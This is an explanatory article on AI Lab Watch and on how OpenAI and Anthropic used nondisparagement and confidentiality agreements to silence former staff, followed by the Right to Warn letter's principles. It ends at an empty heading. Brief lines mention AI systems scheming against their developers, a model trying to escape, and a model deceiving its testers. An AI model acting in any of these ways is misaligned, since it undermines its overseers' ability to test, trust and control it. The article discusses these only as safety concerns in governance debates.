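# AI Lab Watch on employee speech and whistleblowing at AI companies, 2024

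## What AI Lab Watch was and what it asked companies to promise

AI Lab Watch was a website and newsletter about the safety practices of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI strategy and governance, wrote it alone. He announced it on 30 April 2024, in *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, as an unincorporated project with no funding and no ties to any organisation. Since September 2025 the homepage has carried a notice that Stein-Perlman no longer maintains the site, though he may return to it or hand it to someone else.

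He wrote mostly about how companies test their models, secure them and plan for dangerous ones. A small part of his writing was about whether the companies' employees are free to criticise them. That question drew wide attention in mid-May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had been tying departing employees' equity to a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Stein-Perlman had raised the question with the companies some weeks earlier.

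### The scorecard, the blog and the reference pages

The site centred on a scorecard. Stein-Perlman listed actions that a company could take to reduce extreme risks from AI, looked for public evidence that each company had taken them, and turned the results into percentages. He weighted each action by its importance for safety and by how much it revealed about a company. He said the weights and many of the scores were largely judgment calls, and he endorsed the site's text more than its numbers.

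He later rebuilt the scorecard from scratch. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the website then had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing and that he knew of no good way to play them down without losing what they conveyed. On the AI Lab Watch homepage in July 2025, Anthropic scored 27%, DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. No other company scored above 5%.

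The first version of AI Lab Watch graded companies partly on how they treat staff who speak up. A critical reader who went through the criteria soon after the launch estimated that about 30% of the internal governance points went to whistleblower policies and another 20% to not using nondisparagement agreements. The reader thought this odd, partly because California law already protects whistleblowers. Another reader wanted to add a separate row for transparency, covering whether a company encourages or discourages whistleblowing. Stein-Perlman was open to the idea but wanted criteria that anyone could check without relying on his private judgment.

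By July 2025 AI Lab Watch had dropped its internal governance category. The seven that remained were risk assessment (27% of the total weight), preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers (21%), helping outside safety research (14%), preventing misuse (12%), preparing for extreme security (12%), sharing information about risks (8%) and planning (6%). None of them is about staff speech. Detailed grades on that come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes its own index of AI companies. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) separately grades, among other things, whether staff can report anonymously and still exchange messages with the investigator. Four companies received a 10 on that point and three received a zero.

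The blog followed a few weeks after the scorecard. Its post on outside testing of AI models opened with "New blog: AI Lab Watch". LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, released the post as a podcast episode on 24 May 2024. Stein-Perlman also kept reference pages on companies' commitments, policy advocacy and lapses of integrity. These were separate from the scorecard and did not affect companies' scores. After the launch, he wrote about staff speech mostly in these pages and the short posts that announced them.

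AI Lab Watch published little about employee speech or whistleblowing. None of the twenty posts that Stein-Perlman put on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, between December 2023 and February 2025 has either topic in its title.

### Why an outside monitor depends on staff

Stein-Perlman worked from public information, which limited what his scores could capture. At the launch, readers told him that his security scores looked wrong, since Google has far more experience protecting its systems than OpenAI or Anthropic. He had the same impression but could not find criteria that would capture it using public information, so he asked for suggestions.

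The same problem arises with almost any safety practice. If a company announces that it tests each model for dangerous abilities before release, an outsider can record the announcement. But only staff know whether the team had two days or two months for the tests, and whether anyone overruled the results. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a later appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, is based on this point. It argues that because the technology is complex and proprietary, many of the risks are visible only to people with internal access.

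Two kinds of contract can keep those people quiet. A nondisparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, even with true statements based on public facts. An engineer who has signed one would break it by telling a reporter that the company's published safety plan is weak. A confidentiality agreement forbids someone to reveal non-public information, such as the results of an unpublished test. It may also cover the existence of the contract itself, in which case the engineer cannot explain why they are staying silent.

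A company can back such promises with money. Vested equity is a share in the company that an employee has already earned as pay. Under a common arrangement, a grant vests over four years, with nothing before the first anniversary (the "cliff"), so someone who leaves after two years keeps half. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post about which former staff might be under nondisparagement agreements, a former OpenAI employee reported leaving before the cliff with no vested equity and never signing such an agreement. Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern, such as when a manager dismisses an employee for telling the board that a team skipped a safety test.

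Someone in Stein-Perlman's position misses the criticism and also cannot tell whether a silent former employee has no complaints or has signed an agreement not to voice them, so he cannot treat the silence as evidence of satisfaction.

It is less certain how much of the silence comes from nondisparagement agreements. Another former OpenAI employee, commenting on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, could not recall weighing the financial penalties. The commenter had signed and thought that signing probably had some effect, but had always assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. The commenter wrote that many researchers did feel unable to criticise AI companies outside a small circle, and listed confidentiality agreements as the first reason, because they rule out criticism based on things seen inside the company. This is only one person's memory, but it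 suggests that a company could give up nondisparagement agreements and hear little more criticism from its former staff.

### The questions he sent in April 2024

About a week before the site opened to the public, Stein-Perlman sent several companies a long list of questions, mostly about testing, security and corporate governance. He published the list on 1 May as *Questions for labs* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Three of the questions are about employee speech.

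He asked the companies whether they could promise that they did not use nondisparagement agreements or otherwise discourage current and former staff and board members from talking candidly about their experiences. He also asked whether staff had a process to follow if they were worried about safety, and where the company had described it. OpenAI had announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors as one of several governance improvements, and he asked the company for details because he wanted to see the policy behind it.

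Stein-Perlman received almost no useful replies. He couldn't reach Microsoft, and one person who wrote back in a personal capacity answered none of his questions. After publication, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, sent corrections and clarified a couple of policies, which led Stein-Perlman to raise Anthropic's score from 45 to 48. Most of his questions for the company remained unanswered. No other company had sent him substantive corrections.

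It would be a mistake to read much into the missing replies. The companies had a week to respond, and Stein-Perlman said he had not tried hard to get answers and did not mean to shame anyone for failing to reply. One commenter said no sensible company would answer a question in writing about its duties to investors without consulting its lawyers at length, and the same may well hold for a question about its employment contracts. The list does show that he was asking for a promise about nondisparagement agreements before the public knew what OpenAI's contained.

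### The commitments post of 31 May 2024

By the end of May the OpenAI agreements were news, and Stein-Perlman returned to the subject in a short post, *AI companies' commitments*, written mainly to announce AI Lab Watch's reference page of the same name. The post ends with a list of good commitments that no company had made. The first was to stop deploying a model once it has demonstrably tried to escape, and the second was anything concrete about using external auditors. The third was "whistleblower protection stuff", which had a single item: "Never use non-disparagement agreements or otherwise discourage people from publishing concerns". He allowed one exception, for preventing the release of trade secrets and dangerous information.

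"Otherwise discourage" is broad enough to cover a threat to someone's equity, a manager's quiet warning, or a confidentiality agreement so wide that an employee could not mention a skipped test. The exception for trade secrets and dangerous information narrows the promise, but how much depends on terms that he left undefined. A training method is plainly a trade secret, and instructions for making a pathogen are plainly dangerous information. An internal finding that a model deceives its testers is harder to classify. The company would be the first to decide, and it would have an interest in calling the finding a secret. If the former OpenAI employee is right that confidentiality is the greater constraint, most of the promise's practical effect depends on how a company interprets this exception.

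The item also doesn't mention a procedure for raising concerns inside the company or people who had already signed. The Right to Warn letter, which current and former employees of AI companies published four days later, went a good deal further. A running LessWrong post about the OpenAI departures, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, which is apparently also by Stein-Perlman, does discuss past signatories. When OpenAI said that it would no longer strip people of equity for refusing to sign, the post called this "slightly good" and added that the company should free all past employees from their nondisparagement obligations. It also said that OpenAI's integrity should be judged by whether the company had threatened to take people's equity, regardless of whether it had done so.

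Stein-Perlman argues in the commitments post that when a company decides on any good action, such as changing its contracts, it should announce the decision and, where relevant, demonstrate that it is following through. An announcement draws attention to the action, lets the company take credit for it, makes the company more likely to do what it said, and may prompt competitors to do the same. He also wanted companies to explain their plans for various situations, while keeping those plans distinct from binding commitments.

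It is hard to demonstrate what a company's contracts say, because outsiders see them only if someone shows them. A company could publish its standard exit paperwork. Failing that, former staff can say whether they are bound, but only if they are free to answer. This is roughly what happened with *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, which listed people who might be under an agreement and removed names as those people reported that they had never signed or, in one case, that OpenAI had recently released them.

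Stein-Perlman accepted that some promises should be conditional, and he described two kinds of condition. The first is evidence of danger. A company that doubts AI is very risky can still commit to a safety measure that takes effect if certain warning signs appear. He pointed to responsible scaling policies as a related idea. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. The second condition is action by competitors. Some measures would do good if every leading company adopted them but would be burdensome and ineffective for one company alone. He argued that a company should promise to adopt such measures once it has assurance that the others will too, and should explain what would count as assurance.

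He attached neither condition to the item on nondisparagement agreements, presumably because letting former staff speak does not depend on how capable the models are and does some good even if only one company does it. But the first company to do it will attract more criticism than competitors whose former staff may not talk, so it may look worse than they do despite having the better policy.

The post drew little attention. On the Effective Altruism Forum it received nine points and no comments, while his post four days earlier, on the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board, received 134 points. His faith in announcements also looks less justified now. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a Future of Life Institute report which found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful.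 A promise about contracts may be more durable than most, though, because a company can rewrite its safety policy whenever it likes but cannot easily bind a former employee again after releasing them in writing.

### The integrity page of July 2024

On 10 July 2024, in AI Lab Watch's *New page*, Stein-Perlman announced another reference page, which collected "integrity incidents" at the leading companies. By this he meant, roughly, occasions when a company had lied, broken a promise or behaved shadily. One section covered Anthropic's use of nondisparagement terms, which had just become public. A reader suggested adding what Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, had recently written about his own agreement.

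Stein-Perlman had also meant to compare the companies' overall integrity. He gave up because he had little confidence in his broad judgments, and even less in the ones he could justify to others. He also thought the page was impossible to summarise well, and he worried that readers would judge each company by the length of its section.

One reader noted that the section on Google DeepMind was pleasantly short and asked how much to conclude from that. Stein-Perlman answered "a bit" and gave DeepMind some small credit for mostly not having been caught. But he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the people around him were especially aware of what went on at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also talked more in public and made more commitments, which he thought was good of them but gave them more opportunities to fall short. He knew of no integrity incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company,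 leaving aside Musk's personal conduct, because xAI never talked about safety. He warned readers not to infer that it was trustworthy.

The warning applies especially to exit agreements. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's terms because people who knew about them spoke publicly. If everyone at a company had kept to a confidentiality agreement that also barred them from revealing that it existed, the same terms would not have appeared on the page.

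## How exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic silenced former staff, and how they were changed

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, both left the company in one week of May 2024. Sutskever left with a cordial message, while Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." Other former staff weren't talking either, and outsiders speculated about the reasons. On 17 May, Piper (2024) offered an explanation in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She had seen the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives.

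### What departing OpenAI employees signed

Five days later Vox ran Piper's second report, along with much of the paperwork. Departing employees received a separation letter, and those with vested equity, which OpenAI called "units", had 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose that equity. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue a former employer over things that have already happened, but OpenAI's version went well beyond that.

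*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces the main clauses. One barred "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI made in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban had no end date and could cover true statements, since a derogatory statement, unlike defamation or libel, does not have to be false.

Another clause required the employee to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever". Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it. Because of this secrecy, many employees did not know what they would have to sign until they left.

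Anyone who broke these promises would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. If a former employee's blog post scared off a large investor, OpenAI could in principle have demanded compensation for the lost investment, which might be far more than the person owned. However, one signatory later took legal advice and concluded that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

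The threat to equity was more immediate. A contract normally needs each side to give something, which lawyers call consideration. In return for a signature, OpenAI let people keep their vested equity, which they had already earned. If OpenAI had taken it back, many employees would have lost most of what the company had paid them. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

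OpenAI also rushed departing employees to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, although the separation letter allowed 60. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative said the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that refusing to sign could affect their equity, and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

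Most people gave in and signed. When one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat from saying he might lose his equity to saying he might be unable to sell it. Because OpenAI was a private company, employees could not sell their units on a stock market. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional event at which the company arranges for buyers to purchase staff equity. The new documents excluded anyone who had not signed from all future tender offers, which would have left him with equity that was worth a great deal on paper but that he could not sell.

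OpenAI's authority for both threats came from the founding documents of the holding company that manages its equity. The documents gave the company "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it had dismissed, and to choose who could take part in tender offers. Altman signed them on 10 April 2023.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned two years later. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people. TIME estimated that refusing the nondisparagement agreement put about $2 million of his equity at stake, which he thought was probably about 85% of his family's net worth.

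If he had signed, he would have kept his equity, but he could not have criticised OpenAI or told anyone why he was staying silent. If he had then published a critical essay, even years later, he could have lost the equity and owed damages. He refused, expecting to lose the equity immediately but be free to criticise OpenAI later. He said at the time that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say.

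Even then he was not completely free to speak, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined the company. So the $2 million would have bought him only the right to criticise OpenAI using information he was already allowed to share.

His refusal also left him free to talk about what OpenAI had offered him, because he had never accepted the secrecy clause. He may not have planned this. Those who had signed would have broken their agreements by doing the same.

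Kokotajlo may have kept his equity. OpenAI later said that it had never taken vested equity from anyone, including people who refused to sign. But when he refused, he believed he would lose it, and the people who signed believed they would lose theirs if they didn't.

### OpenAI's retreat

OpenAI first responded after Piper's first article, when a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

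The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said he had not known about it and should have, that he was embarrassed, and that the company was changing the paperwork. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault.

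These explanations are hard to reconcile with the documents. Kwon's signature was on the separation letter that threatened people's units, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. When Vox asked how the clauses had got into the holding company's documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly. Executives do sign long documents without reading every page, so the signatures don't prove that they knew what the documents said. It is harder to believe that nobody in the leadership knew about a threat the company kept making to departing staff.

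The question came up again in April 2025, when twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told the court in a declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit practices, as Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported one side in the lawsuit.

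The claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity may well be true, but the threat worked because people believed it. If nearly everyone signed, the company had little need to carry it out. OpenAI could also have excluded someone from every tender offer and still truthfully said that it had taken no equity back.

On 22 May OpenAI went further, saying that it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI said it would notify former staff.

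Piper called this a huge step forward but wanted OpenAI to promise never to bar anyone from selling equity for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. OpenAI told her only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it did not expect this to change. That would reassure someone who had moved to a competitor, but it did not address former employees who publicly criticised OpenAI.

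The exception for mutual agreements probably covers few people. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that it applied to the group who left to found Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior staff. Piper said it included Sutskever. These are among the people who know most about how OpenAI makes decisions, so the exception may be important despite covering so few.

### The wording of the release emails

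Former employees compared their emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. In one version, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". This covered the whole contract, presumably including the secrecy clause, but it was only a statement of intent, which OpenAI could later change.

Another version said that OpenAI "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". This was a firmer commitment, but it covered only two parts of the contract, the non-disparagement provision and the promise not to recruit former colleagues. One former employee who received it noticed that the secrecy clause still applied, so saying "OpenAI released me from my nondisparagement agreement" would break that clause by revealing that the agreement had existed. This person asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission to say it and got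 it, but others may have stayed quiet.

The difference seems to depend on when people worked at OpenAI. The employee with the narrower release was there in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit and had no equity it could threaten to take away, and believed that staff from after 2019 had received the other wording.

It was also unclear whether an email was enough to release former staff from their agreements. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and became head of research at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. OpenAI had sent her an informal email. In practice, it would be hard for the company to sue someone after telling them in writing, and telling the press, that it had released them. But a cautious person with millions of dollars in unsold equity might still want a signed document.

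### The canaries post

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published on 30 May, expressed doubt that OpenAI had released all former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. It included a list of former staff, drawn partly from a site called AI Watch, which is separate from AI Lab Watch. The post estimated that over 500 people might have signed the agreements, and found only five who had publicly reported a release. Some people on the list held jobs that involved judging AI companies, including Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. The post did not establish whether either had signed.

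The idea came from "warrant canaries". An internet company may post a notice that it has never received a secret government order for its customers' data. If an order arrives, the company takes the notice down, so customers can guess why. The post asked for similar statements from former employees who were free to speak. If Bob and Joe both say that OpenAI has released them and Alice does not, her silence becomes stronger evidence that she is still bound. The evidence is still weak, because Alice may dislike publicity or may never have seen the post.

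Hilton thought the authors had misread a clause against interfering with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers and investors. They had written that it prohibited any action that might damage OpenAI's finances, which would make it very hard for a signatory to regulate the company. Hilton took the clause to mean that people should not steal those relationships for another business. The authors replied that "interference" in contracts usually covers anything that disrupts a business, but they were not lawyers and added his objection to the post.

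Hilton's reading seems more natural, since the clause lists particular relationships and does not mention the company's value. But even without the interference clause, the ban on derogatory statements was broad enough to worry an evaluator, who might reasonably wonder whether a report that ranked OpenAI's safeguards below its competitors' counted as derogatory.

Hilton also argued that people in policy and testing jobs usually avoid criticising particular companies anyway, to appear impartial, and that several of these jobs require them to give up their equity. He still thought it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have issued the agreements so widely. He thought their main effect depended on how constrained people felt, because suing a former employee would have looked terrible, and that some people may not have noticed the clause. His critics replied that outsiders could not check this.

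The best evidence on how widely OpenAI had released former employees came from Piper, who joined the discussion. She had spoken to about half a dozen of them before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had freed them. Because she had found them beforehand, her sample was not skewed toward people with good news to share. Apart from those with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. People who had signed earlier did not always get one but could get a release by asking. She was not surprised that so few had announced their release, and Hilton suggested several reasons, including that most people don't want to attach their names to a controversy. Piper's sample was small, but it makes a selective release look unlikely.

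It is less clear how much more criticism the release allowed. In a comment, Barnes gave reasons critics keep quiet that don't depend on a nondisparagement agreement. She put confidentiality agreements first. Her second reason was the informal power of AI companies. A company might become less willing to collaborate with a critic's organisation, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against the critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Her third was that many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

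Barnes wanted clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, even if they have to disclose confidential information to do so. She also liked Christiano's idea that a company could mark certain public statements as especially important and let its staff anonymously attach public corrections. For example, if a company promised to pause development when a model reached some level of ability, an employee who knew of a secret exception could add a note.

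### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements. The SEC pays rewards to people who report certain violations, and its rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to these rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities.

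This accusation was more serious than the one about public criticism because it concerned employees' ability to go to the government. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its exit process. The SEC generally investigates in private, so the public may not learn whether a complaint led to a long inquiry or to no action.

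### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and presented their company as the more careful one. About a month after the canaries post, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had used similar agreements. He said, based on private information he could not share, that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it or reveal the promise. He did not know of any case of Anthropic withholding vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

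Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, answered in July in a LessWrong comment, collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied nondisparagement to vested equity. It had included nondisparagement terms by default in severance agreements, which offer departing employees extra pay in return for promises, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had decided that this practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed could now say so, he wrote, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

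McCandlish added that Anthropic regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. Habryka asked whether this was "a straightforward lie", since the agreements he knew of had plainly forbidden any mention of the nondisparagement terms. Neel Nanda, the former Anthropic researcher, confirmed that his own agreement had been very explicit about this, but allowed that McCandlish might not have known.

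McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" that it had never offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement. Habryka asked him to confirm outright that it had. Nanda's public account left little to deny and showed that "unclear" was at best a poor description of at least one contract.

Nanda asked whether Anthropic still meant to enforce the agreements on subjects other than safety. He wrote that if the company thought it wrong to ask future employees to sign, it should surely want to release past ones too. Anthropic then released him from his entire agreement. He took this as a good sign but noted that the company's position on everyone else was still uncertain. McCandlish had said the company would continue to honour mutual agreements.

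Some readers thought the comparison with OpenAI was unfair. One commenter had received two severance templates for a startup, one from a prominent investor and one from a law firm, and both contained nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses. A company that dismisses someone often cannot publicly answer that person's complaints without risking a lawsuit or revealing private facts about other staff, so it pays for silence. It keeps the terms secret so that the next person it dismisses does not demand the same money. An employee who refuses loses only a few weeks' or months' pay that they had not yet earned.

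This is a good defence of Anthropic on the question of pressure, because turning down a bonus is much easier than surrendering years of pay. The practice was also narrower, since companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and one employee who left in 2023 reported never receiving such an offer. But the defence does not justify requiring dismissed employees to hide the agreement itself. Anthropic could have kept the sum secret and let people say they had accepted money not to complain. It could also have limited the promise to the circumstances of the dismissal, so that former employees could still criticise the company's safety decisions years later.

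The timing also counts against Anthropic. It started removing the terms ten days after OpenAI announced its own changes, and it told the public only after Habryka forced it to. One reader asked why Anthropic had not spoken up when the OpenAI story broke.

McCandlish had ended his comment by asking people to keep up the pressure on Anthropic. Stein-Perlman responded with requests, but the first ones were about other matters, such as publishing the agreement behind the trust that elects part of the board. He commented only briefly on the contracts, writing, "If I was in charge of Anthropic I just wouldn't use non-disparagement."

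### The promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made a more formal promise in the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which took effect on 15 October 2024. It committed not to impose nondisparagement obligations on employees, job candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. Any nondisparagement clause it did offer would have to leave people free to raise such concerns and to reveal that the clause existed. The new version also included a way for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously.

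This turned McCandlish's forum comment into company policy and addressed the secrecy that Habryka had objected to. It still fell short of what Stein-Perlman wanted, because Anthropic could keep using nondisparagement agreements that covered other subjects. It may be hard to tell what counts as a safety concern. A former employee who says that Anthropic skipped a safety test is clearly raising one, but a former employee who says that its leaders mislead their staff may or may not be, and would have to guess how the company's lawyers would see it.

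Anthropic has also revised the RSP several times since. In the version history on its website, Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. By July, the policy was at version 3.4. Someone deciding whether to speak would need to check the current version.

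## What the Right to Warn letter demanded

Former staff whom OpenAI had released from nondisparagement agreements were still bound by their confidentiality agreements. In an open letter on 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for more freedom to speak. They wanted staff to be able to raise "risk-related concerns" about AI even if no one had broken a law.

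Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who was at DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, writes in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that the coalition emerged after Kokotajlo said publicly that he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all prominent computer scientists, endorsed the letter.

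Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda was the only person to sign by name while employed at one of the companies. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers and had signed partly to show that the letter was not only about OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought the anonymity reflected badly on OpenAI's openness to criticism, but noted that the signatories were a small share of its current and former staff.

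### The argument about secrecy and the law

The signatories argued that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak duties to tell governments what they know about the risks of their systems, and no duty to tell the public. Employees could make up for this, they said, but their confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company that may be causing the problem.

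The signatories also thought that ordinary whistleblower law helped little because it focuses on illegal activity. If a company cuts its safety tests from two months to two days and no law requires the tests, an employee who reports the change is not reporting anything illegal. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer representing Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees for free, made the same point in an article for CNN. Mowshowitz took this as an argument for regulation, since even a safety rule that is hard to enforce gives employees a violation to report.

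Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) reported that Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, disagreed with the letter about the law. He said about 45 states, including California, have "public policy exceptions" that can protect people who report lawful but dangerous conduct, and he thought these should cover an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe. If he is right, the letter overstated the gap in the law. But he was talking about reports to the authorities, and the signatories also wanted to be able to go to the public. An employee relying on such an exception might also have to lose their job and sue before learning whether a court would apply it.

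### The four principles

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a signatory who had left OpenAI, explained what each principle was meant to allow. He defined confidential information as anything non-public about a company. Trade secrets and other intellectual property are a subset of this, covering technical information that a competitor could use to copy a system. A meeting in which managers dismissed a safety problem would usually be confidential but not a trade secret.

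| Principle | Information it frees | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No nondisparagement terms for risk-related criticism | Public information and personal opinions | Anyone |
| 2. A verifiably anonymous reporting process | Confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets | The board, regulators and an independent organisation |
| 3. A culture of open criticism | Confidential information related to a concern, excluding trade secrets | Those three and the public |
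| 4. No retaliation for going public after other processes have failed | All confidential information related to a concern | The public |

The first principle is aimed at contracts like OpenAI's. A company would promise not to make or enforce any agreement that forbids risk-related criticism, so existing agreements would lose their force too. It would also promise not to punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording is broad enough to cover taking back equity and stopping someone from selling it. Saunders complained that OpenAI had still not said whether it would bar critics from selling.

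Saunders quotes a version of this principle, perhaps from an earlier draft, that covers all criticism of a company. The published letter limits it to risk-related criticism, so a company could follow it and still forbid former staff from complaining about pay or managers.

Under the second principle, staff could report a concern anonymously to people outside the company's management. In Saunders' example of a good system, a report goes at the same time to every board member, an official at a relevant regulator, and a technical expert at a government body without regulatory power. Sending it to all of them makes it harder for any one recipient to suppress it. His example of a bad system is a telephone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling and may want to avoid embarrassment.

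The independent organisation would have to keep the details secret, but Saunders wanted it to be credible enough to tell the public, without revealing trade secrets, that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

The case of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests why the signatories did not want to rely on the board alone. By his account, he sent the board a memo about poor security and was officially warned for it. OpenAI later fired him, and he said the company told him it did so rather than just warning him because of the memo. The main official reason was that he had leaked information, which he disputed. Mowshowitz stressed that this was only one side of the story, though OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

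The letter does not explain how an employee could verify that a process is anonymous. Technical measures can hide an employee's name, but if only five people worked on a test, a detailed report about it narrows the possible sources to those five.

The third principle would let employees share the most information in everyday practice. Saunders gives the example of a company whose staff say among themselves that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. Repeating this would not reveal to a competitor how the technology works, but a typical confidentiality agreement forbids it. He also imagines a company that encourages its engineers to post monthly about their safety work, including the problems. If managers quietly reprimanded those who posted bad news, the company would be breaking the principle even without a written rule against criticism. The principle would not protect someone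 who used the posts to attack a manager over something unrelated to AI risk.

A later exchange with an Anthropic employee shows how hard this would be. Zac Hatfield-Dodds wrote under *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, a page of brief notes on LessWrong, that he felt free to discuss his views in public, but that being accurate without revealing anything confidential took far more effort than people might think. He said he routinely ran comments past several colleagues first, and he endorsed Anthropic's policy of treating information as confidential by default. A critic in the same discussion replied that Anthropic staff had wanted to tell him more about possible changes to the company's safety policy but could not, although a safety policy is not a trade secret. A company that adopted the third principle would have to let staff discuss such changes when they bear on a risk.

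### Who decides that a process has failed

The fourth principle drew the most criticism. Under it, a company would promise not to retaliate against people who publish risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first, but they wanted staff to be free to go to the public until then.

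The letter does not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. Saunders offers one clear test. In his example, a company gives itself 30 days to say how it will deal with a concern. An employee, Eve, reports one, hears nothing for 30 days, and then talks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. He would not excuse her if she skipped the process and posted an angry message containing intellectual property.

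A deadline works when the company stays silent, but not when it replies on day 20 that it has investigated and found no problem. Eve may think the investigation was a sham, while her managers may think she lost the argument. Saunders says companies should avoid retaliating against people who publicly claim that the process has failed, so in practice Eve would be the first to decide whether it had. The independent organisation from the second principle could settle such disputes, but the letter doesn't give it that job.

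The fourth principle also protects trade secrets less than the third does. The third explicitly excludes them, while under the fourth, people need only avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily". This may be unavoidable, since a dangerous flaw in a training method is hard to prove without describing the method. But the employee would be the first to judge what was necessary.

The third and fourth principles also overlap confusingly. An employee who reveals that a team had two days for its safety tests discloses confidential information but probably no trade secret. The third principle seems to allow this immediately, while under the fourth such concerns should go through the internal process first.

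### Objections and replies

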